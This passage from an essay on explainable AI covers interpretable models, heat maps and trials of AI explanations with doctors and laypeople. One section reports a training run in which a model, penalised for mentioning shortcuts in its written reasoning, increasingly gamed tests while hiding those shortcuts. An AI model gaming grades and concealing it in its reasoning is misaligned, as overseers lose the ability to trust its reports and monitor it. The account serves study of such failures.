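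Rudin and her colleagues also found three rules that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can apply these rules to himself in a few seconds. He can also see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and object to it.

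Larger comparisons have found similar results for tabular data, meaning data that fit in a spreadsheet. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared additive models, in which a person can inspect what each variable contributes, with other machine-learning methods on twenty data sets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The National Early Warning Score did do worse than the best machine-learning model, but experts designed it to be added up by hand, and a newer interpretable model might do better with the same records.

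Readable models are harder to build for images because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin's group built a network for mammograms that compares a lesion with stored examples, uses the comparison to describe the lesion's edge, and then predicts whether it is malignant. A radiologist can disagree with the description, but she can't see why the network rated two edges as similar. In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues took a similar approach to text. Their network scores a passage on named concepts and uses a weighted sum of those scores to produce the answer. It classified texts about as accurately as ordinary networks, but the part that assigns the scores remains opaque.

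Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned against requiring explanations for medical AI in a 2021 *Science* paper, but they accept part of Rudin's case. They think complex models may add little when the data consist of a few meaningful variables, but may do much better on images and genetic sequences. If so, London's argument that more patients would die if models had to be interpretable is strongest for mammograms and ECGs, and weakest for loans, bail and child protection, where the data are mostly tables. Lenders, courts and child protection agencies should have to try a good interpretable model before they claim to need an opaque one.

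### What a heat map leaves open

A hospital that keeps an opaque network for its scans can still add heat maps. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that such maps, like those that highlighted the P wave, show which area influenced the network's output but not which feature in that area it used. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, the highlighted area may contain the cloudiness typical of pneumonia, part of the heart's outline, and a texture unrelated to disease. The map could look the same whichever of these the network used.

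Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph in which the map explaining the answer "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Babic and colleagues say such methods give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation.

Comparing several explanation methods has limited value. Schuster and Boge (2025) note in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that nobody has the true explanation to check them against, so all the methods could give the same wrong explanation. They would first check that each method gives consistent explanations for closely related cases.

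*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, replies that approximations can still be useful because they can improve doctors' functional understanding of a system, improve the combined accuracy of doctors and the system, and help doctors justify their decisions. Like Holm's comparison with the ideal gas law, this defence needs support from tests, and researchers have tested the claim about accuracy.

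### Experiments with doctors and patients

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test in *JAMA* in 2023. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), they recruited clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states and chose at random who saw explanations with the AI's predictions. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure, such as pneumonia or heart failure. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

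Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that ordinary predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased predictions without explanations lowered it by 11.3. When the biased predictions came with heat maps, accuracy fell by 9.1 points. The difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, is also consistent with the maps preventing more than half of the loss. The bias was visible in the maps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

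More recent experiments use large language models, which can explain a diagnosis in fluent prose. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues showed 153 primary care doctors pictures of skin conditions. They randomly gave each doctor either a bare prediction with a confidence figure or one with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation as well. Without help, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. A bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7.

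Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with no explanation. On average they did 8.1 points worse with the written explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268), and the confidence interval runs from 21 points worse to 4 points better. The written explanation may have hurt the doctors' performance considerably or not at all, but a large benefit looks unlikely.

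Xu and colleagues also found that wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, which they attribute to the doctors' expertise. It may partly be that the doctors had little accuracy to lose, since they were right only about one time in nine without help. Still, medical students deferred to the system more than the doctors did on the same task, which suggests that experience matters. One benefit of the written explanations was that doctors who received them were better at knowing when they were likely to be right.

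In a second experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether a picture showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. On their own, they were right 69.7% of the time. The network correctly classified ten of the twelve pictures each person saw.

| What people saw | Change when the network was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
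| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

All the explanations made people follow the network more, whether or not it was right. Because it was right five times in six, the written explanation still gave the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction. A less accurate network would change that. If *a* is the share of cases the network gets right, and people react to it in the same way, the written explanation beats the bare prediction only when

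(13.4 − 8.6) × *a* > (21.1 − 14.6) × (1 − *a*)

which means when *a* is above about 58%. People would then be better off with the explanation because it persuades them to follow a good network. It would not protect them from the network's mistakes, since for that they would have to follow its wrong answers less often.

This is a problem for studies that leave out cases where the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the advice was correct, so any explanation that made people agree more would have raised their measured accuracy, even one unrelated to the patient.

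Specialists may benefit more from explanations in their own vocabulary. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that 76 dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with such explanations than with an AI system that gave none. Heat maps helped less in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Predictions raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

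The most favourable result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone, and others got help from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis (p = 0.040).

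But GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it didn't, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also got slightly more accurate advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every version was equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

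Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis about 30% of the time, with or without the full reasoning. With the list of five, they adopted a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors are taught to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too soon.

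Citing sources may not prevent this sort of mistake either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 questions each, with a language model that cited passages to support its answers. The researchers didn't warn them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

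### Seeing how predictions turn out

People can also learn when to rely on a system by finding out whether its predictions came true. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this outcome feedback with explanations in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of which facts had influenced the system's estimate, some learned after each case what the couple had decided, and some got both.

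Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how far people moved towards the system's estimate:

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − system's estimate)

Someone who starts at 30%, sees the system's 70% and settles on 50% has moved halfway, which gives a score of 0.5. Outcome feedback clearly raised this score in both experiments. Charts of what influenced the system's predictions overall raised it slightly in the first experiment but not clearly in the second, and charts of what influenced its prediction for the particular couple had no clear effect in either. Feedback also improved the accuracy of people's final estimates more than the charts did, but neither helped much.

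A speed-dating website can show people outcomes within days, but a judge may wait two years to learn whether a released defendant was arrested again. For decisions like the judge's, someone needs to collect the outcomes of many cases and compare them fairly, as researchers do in a trial.

### Models that write out their own reasoning

Many general-purpose models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer can depend on what they wrote. This reasoning is therefore a more promising source of explanations than a post hoc imitation, but training can make it less reliable.

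Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high grade without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions instead of solving the problem. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

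*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs are reliable, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

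Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts when it was probably taking more. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but regulators have reason to be careful about what they ask for. If a lender's model writes that it refused an applicant because of her postcode and the regulator objects, the lender could train the model until its reasoning no longer mentioned postcodes, and the model might still use them.

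### Finding faults and correcting records

In most of these experiments, people used an explanation to judge one output on the spot. Explanations work better for developers looking for faults, who can treat a doubtful explanation as a lead and test it. Babic and colleagues make an exception for this use. Interpretable models can expose faults too. Researchers discovered the pneumonia network's mistake about asthma because they had trained a rule-based model on the same data, and anyone with medical training could see that something was wrong with its rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

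People affected by a decision most often need to find mistakes in their records. Rudin counts 137 facts that someone enters by hand for each COMPAS assessment. If 1% of entries are wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that an assessment contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 75%

Glenn Rodriguez, the New York prisoner who lost his parole after such an error, knew which entry was wrong. A post hoc account of which facts usually matter would not have shown him how much that entry had changed his score. Babic and colleagues suggest letting people ask for a system's output with different inputs. The company could have run COMPAS again with the corrected answer and given him both scores without revealing how the program works. With an interpretable model, he could have calculated both scores himself and would not have had to trust the company.

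Babic and colleagues would insist on an interpretable model when a system rations something scarce, such as a program that predicts kidney damage to decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. They think fairness requires clear rules that everyone can know in advance, and would give up some accuracy for them. But they would choose the more accurate network for detecting abnormal heart rhythms, even if it was opaque. Regulators have different needs, and a targeted explainer can show them a disputed variable's effect without making the whole model readable.

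Insurers probably forecast how long patients need care mostly from tabular records, so an interpretable replacement for nH Predict might well be about as accurate. With such a model, Gene Lokken's family could have checked whether the company had his age and injuries right, but the staff target would still have been in place.
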